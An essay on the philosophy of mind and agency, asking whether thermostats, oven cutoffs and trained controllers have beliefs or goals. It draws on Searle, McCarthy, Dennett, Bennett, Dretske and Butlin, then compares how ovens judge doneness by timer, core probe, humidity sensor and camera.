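The philosopher John Searle thought that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats must be wrong. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he called McCarthy's thermostat a "hunk of metal on the wall". The article is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols.

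He argues that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that these facts are counterexamples to any theory that denies them. He also argues that the theory would be useless as a science of the mind. Such a science should explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver, but if McCarthy is right, "the mind is everywhere".

Searle also asked what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs. The beliefs would need content and conditions under which they were true, and they would have to be the sort of thing that can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He regarded everyday remarks about what a thermostat "perceives" as metaphors, which he thought come naturally because our tools extend our own purposes.

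Searle returned to the subject in his 1984 Reith Lectures on BBC radio. In *Can Computers Think?*, the published version of one lecture, he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named the same three he had listed in 1979. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

The lecture's main argument is that a computer program consists of symbols defined only by their form, while beliefs have meaning, and form alone is not enough to produce meaning. This argument doesn't directly apply to a bimetal thermostat, whose disc follows a program only in the trivial sense that, in Searle's example, the pen on his desk follows the program "Stay there". The disc bends because it is hot, not because of the form of any symbol. Searle would not think this causal connection enough for belief, because he rejected a similar proposal to give a computer meaning by putting it in a robot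 with cameras and legs. But his case against the thermostat then rests mainly on the claim that thermostats obviously lack beliefs, which he said in 1980 he was asserting "without argument".

McCarthy drafted a reply the same year, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), in which he denied holding that all machinery has beliefs. Searle had listed telephones, tape recorders and light switches among the machines that would count as having them, but McCarthy's original remark was about machines that can solve problems. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. His example was telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands what it is to be fooled, and the prediction is correct.

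McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would invent a number system just to deal with empty sets and single objects, but the system is better with 0 and 1 in it. In his 1983 article, he likened the thermostat to 1 and a stone to 0. The comparison is a fair answer to the objection that minds would then be everywhere, because we can call both 1 and 1,000,000 numbers and still say how they differ. Dennett's enriched thermostat works similarly, because it describes what a device would need to gain to become more like us. Even if Searle thinks this description is wrong, he can't fairly say that the theory offers no account of how thermostats differ from us.

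Whether "belief" is the right word for the simplest cases is less clear, and McCarthy later partly conceded this. In his unpublished notes, *Themes from John Searle* (1987), he responded to the "vigor" of the objections by speaking of "weak" mental qualities, internal states that correlate with behaviour in only some of the ways that a person's mental qualities do. This standard is much easier to meet than his 1979 one, which required the ascription to express the same information about a machine as about a person. To have a weak belief that a room is too cold, a thermostat only has to call for heat, whereas a person who believes this may put on a jumper or complain to the landlord.

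McCarthy still doubted a sharp break between weak beliefs and ordinary ones. He imagined a heating system that adjusts each room to suit whoever is in it. If a child carries grandpa's pipe into her bedroom, one might warn her that the system will think he came too and will make the room as warm as he likes it. He thought even the system's designers would need to talk about it this way. He ended the notes by saying that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities wasn't clear to him.

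### A want has to unite different behaviours

Bennett (1993), who largely agreed with Dennett, proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He assumed that chemistry could in principle explain each of an animal's movements, and more deeply than its wants could, and asked why anyone should ever prefer to explain them by its wants. It isn't enough to answer that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we may look at the animal however we please. Bennett thought the second answer was why Dennett's account included thermostats.

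His own answer was that saying something wants an outcome can reveal a pattern that a chemical description would miss. Under this unity condition, we may say that something wants an outcome only if the want unites behaviours that no single trigger-and-response rule covers.

Bennett imagined an aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This rule describes all of its apparent food-seeking, so adding that it wants food and thinks it can get some explains nothing.

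He contrasted it with an animal that finds food by various smells and sounds, and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. No single smell, sound or movement is common to every case. The cases are alike in that the animal can do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, which is why we may say that the animal wants food. Saying so also lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

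Bennett's first statement of the pattern did not allow for mistakes by the animal, so he revised it. In the revised version, the animal's surroundings need only resemble, to its senses, surroundings in which it could get food. The animal then moves in a way that would probably get it food if the resemblance were accurate. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes snaps at bark blown past by the wind. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it wanted a fly and mistook the bark for one.

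The same method helps us decide *what* an animal wants. A monkey might give an alarm call to make its companions believe a leopard is near, or only to make them climb trees. To support the first interpretation, we need cases in which the call would make them believe a leopard is near but wouldn't make them climb.

The rule "opens above the trip temperature" describes everything a one-shot cutoff does in normal working order. Whatever has gone wrong in the oven, the cutoff responds only to the heat that reaches its pellet, and always in the same way. Saying that it wants to prevent a fire adds nothing to the rule. We also couldn't tell whether it wants an open circuit, a cooler oven or an undamaged house, because it never does anything that would serve one of these without the others.

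The rule has an exception, the nuisance trip, in which an ageing pellet opens even though the oven has no fault. Saying that the device wants something doesn't help here either, because a device that wanted only to stop dangerous overheating should have stayed closed. We needn't say that the pellet made a mistake. Bennett said that when a vending machine accepts the wrong coins, we can deny that there is any "error" in its behaviour without denying that more complex animals make errors. The false trip is still a fault by the manufacturer's standards.

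Bennett gave the thermostat a little more credit. He thought it shows the "bare skeleton" of wanting and believing, in which a thing does A because it wants G and thinks that A will bring G about. An ordinary vending machine lacks this skeleton, since it does nothing to get coins into itself. But an oven thermostat can be described with just two rules, that it opens above 185 °C and closes below 175 °C. Saying that "it wants to stay near 180 °C" unites these rules, which makes the case slightly stronger for the thermostat than for the one-shot cutoff. Still, replacing two short rules with one sentence is a very small gain.

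The gain could be much larger for an oven guard with six warning signals and five methods of lowering the temperature, where any of the five methods may be out of order. At least one method still works in 31 combinations, so there are 6 × 31 = 186 situations even if only one signal appears at a time. A list of triggers and responses could need an entry for each. "It does whatever it can to lower the temperature" covers them all, and it would let us predict that the guard will try something else if a vent jams. On Bennett's view, we would begin to be justified in saying that this guard wants something.

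### How many rules, and in whose words?

Bennett accepted that his condition makes wanting a matter of degree. He didn't say how many kinds of behaviour a want must unite, but he argued that some things can still have no wants at all. The one-shot cutoff is a good candidate for such a thing. Dennett's clam is harder to classify. Dennett said that once a clam believes there is danger about, it won't relax its grip on its shell until it is convinced that the danger has passed. If one kind of disturbance always triggers the same closing movement, Bennett would have to treat the clam like the animal with tentacles, but the case for saying that it believes or wants something would be stronger if biologists found that it responds to danger in several different ways.

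Counting rules is also less straightforward than the imaginary guard suggests. Suppose the guard tries its five methods in a fixed order until the temperature falls. That one short instruction covers all 186 situations. It doesn't clearly show that the guard fails Bennett's test, because it mentions the result that the guard is supposed to be seeking. But we can also describe the thermostat by a result, as heating the oven until it reaches 185 °C, or by a trigger, as opening its contacts at 185 °C. The device does exactly the same thing under both descriptions.

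A more serious worry is that the condition depends on the observer's vocabulary. We could call any surroundings in which Bennett's second animal can get food "foodish", and any movement that gets it "feeding". Then "in foodish surroundings it feeds" is a single rule, and the animal no longer seems to want food, although only our words have changed. Conversely, an observer with no concept of temperature might list a stuck thermostat, a failed fan and a badly placed switch as unrelated triggers for the cutoff, and conclude that only a wish to protect the oven could unite them.

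Bennett has a partial answer. He required the trigger to be a single kind of *sensory* input, such as a particular smell or patch in the visual field, and the response to be a single kind of movement. He also took the simple link between them to correspond to a single mechanism. "Foodish" surroundings don't count as a single trigger, because they reach the animal as different smells and sounds. The cutoff's trigger, heat, meets the requirement because the same pellet melts whatever the source of the heat. The test therefore depends on how the animal or device works rather than on the observer's vocabulary.

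This preserves the verdict on the cutoff, but it means we can no longer apply the condition just by watching what something does, because two devices that behave alike may differ inside. It may also be unclear what counts as a single mechanism. The imaginary guard has several sensors, but they might all feed one processor. Formal versions of the stances compare how probable each description makes the observed behaviour. This avoids some of the counting, but we still have to choose the descriptions.

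Bennett found another gap in his earlier account, which had not ruled out that the pattern was a coincidence. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb to get food, and now it can get food only by digging. Unless something connects its past successes, they give us no reason to expect it to dig. Bennett suggested two connections, either of which would justify the prediction. Evolution may have kept the animal's various mechanisms because they got food for its ancestors, or the animal may have learned from experience which movements bring food.

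He mentioned in passing that deliberate creation could also give us a reason to predict new behavior. He was setting aside the idea of a creator of animals, but ovens do have designers. If engineers gave the imaginary guard all its responses in order to keep the oven cool, we would have a reason to expect it to cool the oven in a situation we had never seen. Knowing what the designers of a one-shot cutoff intended gives us no such new prediction, because the cutoff can act in only one way.

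## Does it matter that someone designed the switch for this job?

Knowing what engineers meant a device to do can make its behaviour easier to predict. Many people also treat the engineers' intention as a reason to deny that the device has a goal. They say the cutoff has only a *derived purpose*, one it has because its maker or user has it. The engineer wants to prevent fires, and the switch is a means to that. This is a fair description of the cutoff, but it is less clear that having a designer would stop a device from also having a goal.

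### What the switch is there for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a part's function is, roughly, whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the function. Ovens have cutoffs because cutoffs break the circuit at a dangerous temperature. Most cutoffs never open, so the explanation for any one of them has to refer to what others of its kind do, or to what its designer expected it to do.

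Wright's account applies whether an engineer or natural selection put the part there, but it counts too many things as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hose leaks gas that poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning them isn't its function. One remedy is to count an effect as a function only if it has the right kind of history, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. Deliberate design is an obvious addition.

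Even a sound account of functions would not settle whether the cutoff has a goal. As Butlin points out, a heart can do its job well or badly without pursuing anything. The cutoff is there to prevent overheating, but it is a further claim that it *wants* to prevent overheating. The fact that someone built it for that job doesn't by itself show that the further claim is false.

### Searle's three kinds of intentionality

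The usual way to fill this gap relies on a distinction of Searle's. *Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for being about something or directed at something, and it covers beliefs and fears as well as intentions. Searle separates three cases:

- *Intrinsic*: a cook's fear of fire is about fire, whatever anyone else makes of it.
- *Derived*: the words "hot surface" on an oven door are about heat only because people use those marks that way.
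- *As-if*: someone says that the dough "wants" to rise. For Searle this isn't a kind of intentionality at all, only a manner of speaking.

The cutoff falls under the second and third headings. When a technician treats an open cutoff as a sign that the oven overheated, that meaning is derived. Saying "It wants to prevent a fire" attributes only an as-if goal to the cutoff.

In the 1980 article where he mocked McCarthy's thermostat, Searle allowed that a man-made machine could think if it reproduced the causal powers of a brain, so his verdict didn't depend on the device having been designed. We can use his distinction to sort devices once we know which ones really have goals or beliefs, but not to work out what a designed device would need in order to have them.

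### Why the heat is connected to the contacts

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske gave the most careful argument that a designer's role matters. It starts from two ways of asking why something happened. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) calls an event a *triggering cause* if it comes before an effect that regularly follows it. A *structuring cause* is whatever made that trigger produce that effect. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating. The structuring cause is the work of the people who connected the thermostat to the boiler. If they had connected it to the doorbell instead, the same drop would have rung the bell.

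Dretske wanted to know how the *meaning* of an internal state could ever help to explain behaviour. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, and the word she is singing may have a meaning, but the meaning has nothing to do with the breakage. Perhaps beliefs are like that, and only their physical properties move our limbs. Dretske replied that meaning can matter as part of a structuring cause. On Butlin's summary, a system's behaviour is an action in Dretske's sense if it meets three conditions:

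1. Some internal state of the system goes along with some condition in its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state goes along with that condition.

Butlin illustrates the conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. A better comparison for the cutoff is a cat that once burned its paw on a glowing hob and has avoided glowing hobs since.

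| | One-shot cutoff | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | The pellet has melted. | The cat's visual system responds to a glowing ring. |
| What the state goes along with | A temperature of about 152 °C at the pellet | A ring hot enough to burn |
| Behaviour it triggers | The contacts part. | The cat steps around the ring. |
| Structuring cause | An engineer knew when the pellet would melt and built the switch around it. | A burn followed the sight of a glowing ring, and the cat's brain linked the sight to keeping away. |
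| If the state had not gone along with heat | An engineer who wrongly thought that it did would have built the same switch. | There would have been no burn, and the cat would not have learned to keep away. |

The argument depends on the last row. The fact that glowing means heat helped form the connection that now moves the cat's legs. The fact that melting means heat affected the switch's wiring through the engineer, who had presumably measured it. The engineer would have wired the switch the same way if that belief about the pellet had been false. To explain why the contacts part when the pellet melts, we have to cite what the engineer knew.

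This is a much better argument than just pointing out that the switch has a maker, but it has consequences that many people would reject. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, so on Dretske's account no belief or desire explains why it does this. Dretske accepted this and held that there are no innate beliefs.

Dennett objected that trial and error over a species' history could give internal states a meaning just as trial and error in one lifetime could. Cuckoo chicks that cleared the nest survived because the round things beside them really were rivals. But if selection gives the cuckoo's internal states a meaning, it is hard to see why a manufacturer's trial and error shouldn't do the same for a cutoff, since engineers discard pellets that melt at the wrong temperature and keep the rest. Butlin mentions one quick defence of the learning requirement,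 that without it thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He calls this defence unsatisfying, and it does seem to assume what the argument was meant to establish, that thermostats aren't agents.

Jerry Fodor, also a philosopher, raised a different objection. On Dretske's account, an animal can be mistaken only after learning ends and the state's meaning becomes fixed. Fodor questioned whether learning has such a definite end. If our cat shies away from a red but cold pan lid a day after the burn, it may be mistaken about heat, or it may still be learning what to avoid.

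### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett was arguing against the idea that anybody has underived purposes. In a 1987 essay he described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. American mints once struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same blanks as the quarter, and ordinary coin detectors couldn't tell the two apart. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts a quarter-balboa. If a Panamanian drinks company then installs the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

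When a bimetal disc serves as an oven's safety cutoff, opening every few minutes is a sign of a fault, but that becomes its job if a repairer fits it elsewhere as a regulating thermostat.

Most of Dennett's opponents would agree about the coin machine but deny that it tells us anything about people. He answered with a second story. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate until 2401 inside a robot that will look after you. Since you can't foresee what it will face, you build it to find its own energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. It may take up projects that work against you. If a designed thing can have only derived purposes, all the robot's purposes derive from your wish to survive. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, our bodies are survival machines that arose because they preserved genes, so by the same reasoning our purposes would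 be derived too.

The obvious reply is that genes don't want anything. The words on the oven door get their meaning from people who mean something by them, but a cat can't get a want from a process that has none. Dennett answered that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without anything representing that reason, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for their sound. This stretches the word "derived" a long way, but the robot story needs only a weaker conclusion to be useful here. People have goals of their own even though the process that produced them "built" them for something else, so having been built for something can't be what rules out a goal.

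Bennett thought the coin machine was a poor analogy even for Dennett's purposes, because what counts as a mistake for the machine depends on what its present owners want, and so on its use rather than its origin. Evolution concerns origins, and an individual animal doesn't start wanting something new when it gets a new owner. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett replied that he had deliberately picked a device so simple that nobody would claim there was a deep fact about its errors. He said his opponents then had to explain what more complicated cases have that lets us appeal to anything other than purposes in the surroundings. He also denied that a thoughtful designer differs in kind from natural selection. Some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them and others have brilliant insights, but he saw only differences of degree.

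### Can a want have the wrong history?

For thousands of years before anyone thought of natural selection, people said that animals wanted food. Bennett took this as evidence that such remarks imply nothing about where an animal came from. Whether an animal wants food depends on how it behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings.

He did give history a smaller role, because something has to make it more than a coincidence that an animal's many mechanisms all lead to food. Evolution and learning can each do this. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argued that a designer can too, provided the designer put the mechanisms in *so that* the animal would get food.

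Bennett applied this even to what he called frozen creatures, which have a rich set of responses but can't change any of them with experience. If a designer made such a creature, we could still explain its behavior by its goals. The common argument is therefore almost backwards, because the designer's intention is what entitles us to talk about the goals of a creature of this kind.

In an earlier book, Bennett described a lake whose behaviour tended to preserve the local wildlife, and said that it lacked a goal only because one simple mechanism explained everything it did. Readers objected that this couldn't be the only reason, and he came to agree that it also mattered that nothing had selected or designed the lake's behaviour for the sake of the wildlife. The cutoff, unlike the lake, was designed for its job, but it fails the unity condition because a single mechanism accounts for its behaviour.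 It may lack other things too, since Bennett didn't claim that his conditions were enough for having thoughts and goals.

Dretske and Bennett disagree about the frozen creature. Dretske holds that it has no beliefs or desires, however resourceful it is, because it has learned nothing. Bennett holds that it can have goals that explain what it does, although he thought the ability to learn was part of what justifies saying that a creature "believes" or "wants" something.

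### Goals from training

Machine learning has made this disagreement less fanciful, because engineers now leave much of a system's wiring to training. Butlin agrees with Dretske that history matters, but thinks learning alone is too weak a condition. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted pictures into a thousand categories. In training, it guessed the category of each picture and then received the correct label, and a procedure adjusted its internal connections to make the right answer more likely. Some pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training made the pattern produce the answer "panda". This meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything.

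Butlin says the difference lies in what the training responds to. AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the system the correct answer and its own answers don't affect which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the feedback is a number called the reward, and each action helps determine the situation the system faces next. To do well, the system has to learn which actions lead to situations where rewards are available.

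One common method keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After acting, the system corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the reward that has just arrived, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose engineers train an oven guard this way and give it 10 points whenever it cools an overheated oven. To cool the oven, it must first unlatch a vent, which earns no points, and then open it. Let γ be 0.9. All estimates start at zero, and the guard corrects each one by half the error. The first time it happens to take both steps in order, the estimate for opening the vent rises from 0 to 5. The second time, unlatching still earns no points, but it leads to a situation whose best action now has an estimated value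 of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for unlatching rises to 2.25. With repetition, the estimates for opening and unlatching approach 10 and 9. The guard comes to unlatch the vent because doing so allows it to open the vent and earn the points.

Butlin argues that a system has goals if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. A trained guard keeps its goal even if the engineers then switch off its ability to learn. A language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals on this account, because nothing it produces in training affects what it receives next. In further training by reinforcement, which some developers were already adding in 2022, the model's outputs do affect what it receives next.

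Suppose that engineers record everything the guard does and use supervised learning to train a second guard to copy it. The two behave identically, but Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, because its training never took account of the effects of unlatching the vent. Bennett's account would presumably treat them alike, because it is no accident that the copy has so many ways of cooling an oven. Bennett's answer is more useful for predicting what the guards will do, while Butlin's better explains why each one unlatches the vent. But Butlin's answer is awkward if a factory trains one guard and copies its settings directly into ten thousand ovens, because those copies seem to inherit the learning, and so the goal, while a guard that reached the same settings by imitation would have no goal.

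### Goals and staying alive

The engineers still chose what to reward. Some writers think a goal can't be a system's own if it comes from outside, and that only things that keep themselves going have goals in the full sense. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, gives a recent version based on systems biology. Every physical structure tends to run down. A living cell holds this off by taking in energy and producing the compounds it needs to continue, so its first task is to maintain itself. Bacteria do this, while a virus outside a cell is inert. On this view, present-day machines pursue only goals somebody has assigned them, however intelligent they are.

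By this standard, the one-shot cutoff is about as far from having a goal as a device could be, because acting destroys it and protects something else. A honeybee may also die when it stings, but it has spent its life feeding itself. The burning fat in an overheated oven meets the standard better, because its heat vaporises more fat and the fire can spread. But Hossaini also requires an agent to carry out cycles of thermodynamic work, which may exclude a fire.

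The view explains well why anything should matter to an organism, but it is less convincing as a test for goals in general. Hossaini starts by defining agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, which already excludes assigned goals. People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with staying alive, and someone on hunger strike pursues one that threatens their life. The view also doesn't rule out designed agents. Hossaini worries that engineers could, deliberately or by accident, produce machines that gather their own energy and reproduce, and that these could be dangerous without being very intelligent.

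### Where the designer's knowledge runs out

Even the strictest of these accounts allows a designed thing to have goals of its own. What remains of the premise is Dretske's point about explanation. What an engineer knew or decided explains why the oven has a cutoff, why it opens at 152 °C and not at 100 °C, and why melting separates the contacts. Physics explains the rest, so a goal of the switch's own would explain nothing further.

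The engineers' intentions explain why the trained guard gets points for a cool oven, but the engineers may have no idea why it unlatches the vent so early. It does so because unlatching early led to cooler ovens in its own past. The engineers' ignorance doesn't set the guard apart from the cutoff, since an engineer may also fail to foresee that an ageing pellet will shrink and open the circuit needlessly. But the effects of the pellet's shrinking play no part in causing it to shrink. Cutoffs have also improved through their results, but the manufacturer did the learning, which would count as the switch's own only if the design process counted as part of the device.

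## What does judging doneness add to switching at a temperature?

A pellet cutoff rated at 152 °C responds to its own temperature, the quantity its rule is based on. But no sensor measures doneness. "Done" may mean that the middle of the food is hot enough to be safe, the crust is brown, the batter has set, or the meat is as pink as the cook likes. The oven has to infer these things from what it can measure, such as time, temperature, moisture or colour.

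### Two roasts at 180 °C

Suppose a cook roasts two joints of beef of the same shape, one weighing 1 kg and the other 2 kg, on different days in an oven at 180 °C. USDA's *Is it done yet?* (2022), a fridge magnet from the US Department of Agriculture, gives 145 °F (63 °C) inside the meat as the safe minimum for a beef roast, followed by three minutes' rest. Apart from the figures credited to USDA or to a manufacturer, the numbers in this example are illustrative. They come from treating each joint as a ball that starts at 5 °C and has a surface that stays at 100 °C because water is boiling off it. The temperature at the centre after t minutes is then

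T = 100 − 190 × (e^(−t/τ) − e^(−4t/τ) + e^(−9t/τ) − …) degrees.

The later terms in the brackets soon become negligible. The constant τ measures how slowly heat reaches the middle, and it grows with the square of the joint's thickness. A joint twice as heavy is 26 per cent thicker, which raises τ by 59 per cent, from 49 minutes to 78. The small joint therefore reaches 63 °C after 80 minutes and the large one after 127.

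A *timer* measures only time. If the cook sets it to 80 minutes, the small joint comes out right, but the centre of the large one has reached only 35 °C. At 127 minutes the large joint is right, but the small one has reached 86 °C.

Cooks often try to correct for this by allowing a set number of minutes per kilogram. At 80 minutes per kilogram, the large joint gets 160 minutes and reaches 76 °C, just above the 65–75 °C that Bosch's *User manual and installation instructions* for its HRG7784.1 oven suggests for well-done sirloin. The rule fails because cooking time depends on thickness, not directly on weight. Two 1 kg joints side by side also weigh 2 kg but need only about 80 minutes. USDA's *Roasting Those "Other" Holiday Meats* gives approximate roasting times for planning a meal and tells cooks to measure the temperature before taking the meat out.

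With a *core probe*, the cook doesn't have to judge when the food is done. On the Bosch oven, the cook can choose any core temperature from 30 °C to 99 °C, and in most modes the heating stops when the food reaches it. With the probe set to 63 °C, heating stops after 80 minutes for the small roast and 127 minutes for the large one, and the cook doesn't have to enter either joint's weight. CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation that has tested several smart ovens, considers the probe their biggest benefit.

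The probe can still be in the wrong place. If its tip sits halfway between the centre and the surface of the large joint, it reads 63 °C after 92 minutes, when the centre is only at 44 °C. The sensor is working perfectly, and the error comes from treating the temperature at the tip as the temperature of the coldest part. Bosch reduces this risk by giving the probe three measuring points and telling the cook where to put it. In a whole fish, it goes behind the head, towards the spine.

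The right action at a given temperature also depends on the food and on what the cook wants. At 63 °C a beef roast has reached the official minimum, but minced beef needs 71 °C and chicken 74 °C. Bosch suggests 85–90 °C for pork shoulder and 55–62 °C for medium-rare sirloin, although the USDA safety minimum for both is 63 °C. The controller therefore needs the type of food and the cook's preference as inputs. The cutoff needs neither, because it should open at 152 °C whatever is in the oven.

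### Moisture and appearance

A probe is little use in a pizza, but some Bosch ovens have a sensor for baked goods that measures the moisture in the oven. As food heats up, water evaporates from it and makes the air more humid. Once the surface has dried and a crust has formed, less water escapes and the humidity falls. A simple *humidity rule* might end the bake when the humidity has dropped to 70 per cent of its peak.

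The manual's instructions show how indirect this evidence is. If the cook opens the door more than about five minutes into a bake, the sensor mode stops, presumably because the moist air has escaped. Bosch also warns against using the sensor for part-baked food. Such food has already lost some of its water, so its moisture doesn't follow the usual pattern, and correct readings can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether it is done. The manual separately warns that silicone baking moulds may damage the sensor, which would make the readings themselves wrong.

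Bosch offers the baking sensor for cakes, bread, pizza and frozen potato products. A roast would be harder to judge because moisture mainly reflects what is happening at the surface. If the outsides of the small and large joints dry at the same pace, a humidity rule that suits the small one will stop the large one while its centre is still cold. The manual also recommends putting up to half a litre of water in the pan under roasting meat, which adds steam that doesn't come from the meat.

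An oven can use a camera to monitor the food itself. The June oven of 2016 was an early attempt at this, but it used its camera mainly to recognise the food and choose a programme. Eadicicco (2016) found in a *Time* review, *This Smart Oven Can (Kind Of) Cook for You*, that it could identify 25 foods and recognised an ordinary potato, but not peeled baby potatoes.

A more recent system from Samsung's research institute in Delhi tries to judge when to stop. As Gupta, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring*, describe it, the system works like this:

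1. A camera photographs the raw food, and the oven gets the name of the recipe from the cook or from a recognition program.
2. A trained program turns the photograph into pictures of how that same dish would look when lightly, normally and extra cooked. The cook picks one.
3. During cooking, a second trained program scores how closely each new photograph resembles the chosen picture.
4. The oven stops when the score peaks.

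The scoring program learned to judge from appearance alone how far apart two stages of cooking are. It was trained on pairs of photographs taken during the same cooking session. The correct score for a pair was 1 minus the fraction of the session that passed between them, so two photographs taken ten minutes apart in a 40-minute session should score 0.75. The training photographs came from 1,708 sessions with 30 recipes, each session with a single dish on a plate and the door closed.

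Gupta and colleagues also tried having a program predict doneness or remaining time directly, but this didn't work well on new cases because food varies in thickness, moisture and seasoning, and ovens vary too. They argue that appearance is often a more reliable sign of doneness than time or core temperature. That is true of a croissant, which is done when it is golden brown. A chicken can be golden brown and still unsafe, which is why the USDA magnet reads "You can't tell just by looking!" Similarly, a camera system trained on small beef joints might stop cooking the large one at 80 minutes because the outside looked right.

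Other ovens combine several kinds of evidence. In Livingetc's *Even ovens have AI now!*, the director of the manufacturer Unox Casa says that its SuperOven measures temperature, humidity and air circulation, and that a machine-learning system recognises sequences in the data and predicts the cooking time. A system that also had a core probe and a camera might learn that a joint with a brown surface and a slowly warming centre is thick, and keep cooking it.

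| Method | What it measures | 1 kg joint: when it stops, and centre temperature | 2 kg joint: when it stops, and centre temperature | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer set to 80 minutes | Time | 80 min, 63 °C | 80 min, 35 °C | Any change in the food |
| 80 minutes per kilogram | Time, with a weight from the cook | 80 min, 63 °C | 160 min, 76 °C | A shape that makes the food unusually thick or thin |
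| Core probe set to 63 °C | Temperature at the tip | 80 min, 63 °C | 127 min, 63 °C | A tip outside the coldest part |
| Humidity rule suited to the small joint | Moisture in the oven | 80 min, 63 °C | 80 min, 35 °C | An open door, or steam from a pan of water |
| Camera system trained on small joints | Look of the surface | 80 min, 63 °C | 80 min, 35 °C | Food that browns before its centre is hot |
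| Trained model with probe and camera, working well | Core temperature, its rise, and the look of the surface | 80 min, 63 °C | 127 min, 63 °C | Food unlike its training examples |

The automatic programmes in real ovens don't always meet the standard in the last row. CHOICE's kitchen expert advised cooks to treat manufacturers' settings only as a guide and to watch the food.

### What happens every 30 seconds

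Livingetc also reports that Bosch's Series 8 ovens update their predicted cooking time every 30 seconds, a figure that comes from Bosch. Bosch's *High-performance sensors enhanced by artificial intelligence* (2019), a press release, explains that the oven continually sends its moisture readings to a cloud computing system. A forecasting model there calculates the end of the bake every 30 seconds, and the system can then send the result back to the oven. The model was built by machine learning from anonymised records of earlier bakes of the same type of food. Bosch's *Sensors enhanced by artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the same interval. The HRG7784.1 manual gives no interval, but says that the first forecast appears after about a minute and that the oven updates it continually. The manual also says that this requires an internet connection and doesn't work for every dish.

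So the report matches Bosch's claims, although that is not the same as an independent test. According to the manual, the baking sensor regulates the settings and ends the bake, while the internet connection adds a display of the time remaining. Bosch's *accentline premium oven range*, a product page, likewise says that the humidity sensor adjusts the baking time and artificial intelligence supplies the number of minutes left. Both press releases say that the sensor and the probe also work without the AI. The AI, which has learned from many other people's cakes, therefore seems mainly to help the cook plan, while the sensor's programme ends the bake.

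An oven can also revise a forecast of the time left without any machine learning. *Time left display*, a page from a Miele oven manual, describes an oven that continuously recalculates the forecast from the oven temperature, the target core temperature and how the core temperature has been rising.

The large joint shows how such a calculation could work. Its centre is at 35 °C after 80 minutes and 42 °C after 90, so the gap between the centre and the 100 °C surface has shrunk from 65 degrees to 58. If the gap keeps shrinking by the same proportion every ten minutes, the centre will reach 63 °C after 130 minutes. Repeating the calculation at 100 minutes gives 128, and at 110 minutes it gives the correct answer, 127.

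This method gets more information from a sensor than a threshold does. Both joints pass through 42 °C, and a single reading at that point doesn't distinguish them. But the centre of the small joint has warmed by 11 degrees in the previous ten minutes, and that of the large one by only 7. From this, the oven can calculate that the small joint needs another 23 minutes and the large one another 37, in effect identifying the thicker joint without a scale or a camera.

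### A cockroach, a warbler and a roast

The philosopher Kim Sterelny drew a similar contrast between animals in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. A *detection system* connects one signal with one response. A cockroach runs away when it feels the gust of air that an attacking toad's head pushes in front of it, and it would run from anything else that produced the same gust. In *robust tracking*, an animal uses several cues to keep track of the same thing. Reed warblers use more than one cue, including egg size, to deal with cuckoo eggs in their nests. If one cue is misleading, another may still reveal the cuckoo's egg.

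Sterelny thinks a detection system, which simply connects a signal to a response, is good enough in what he calls a transparent environment, where an animal can directly detect the things that matter to it. Selection can favour something more elaborate only when the signals are less dependable.

The thermal cutoff is clearly a detection system. Its environment is fairly transparent, because an oven with a stuck thermostat will almost always heat the metal around the switch. A core probe with a threshold is also a detection system. The Bosch oven that has both a probe and a baking sensor is largely one too, if it uses the probe for meat and moisture for cakes. In that case it has two detectors, and the cook selects one by choosing a dish from the menu.

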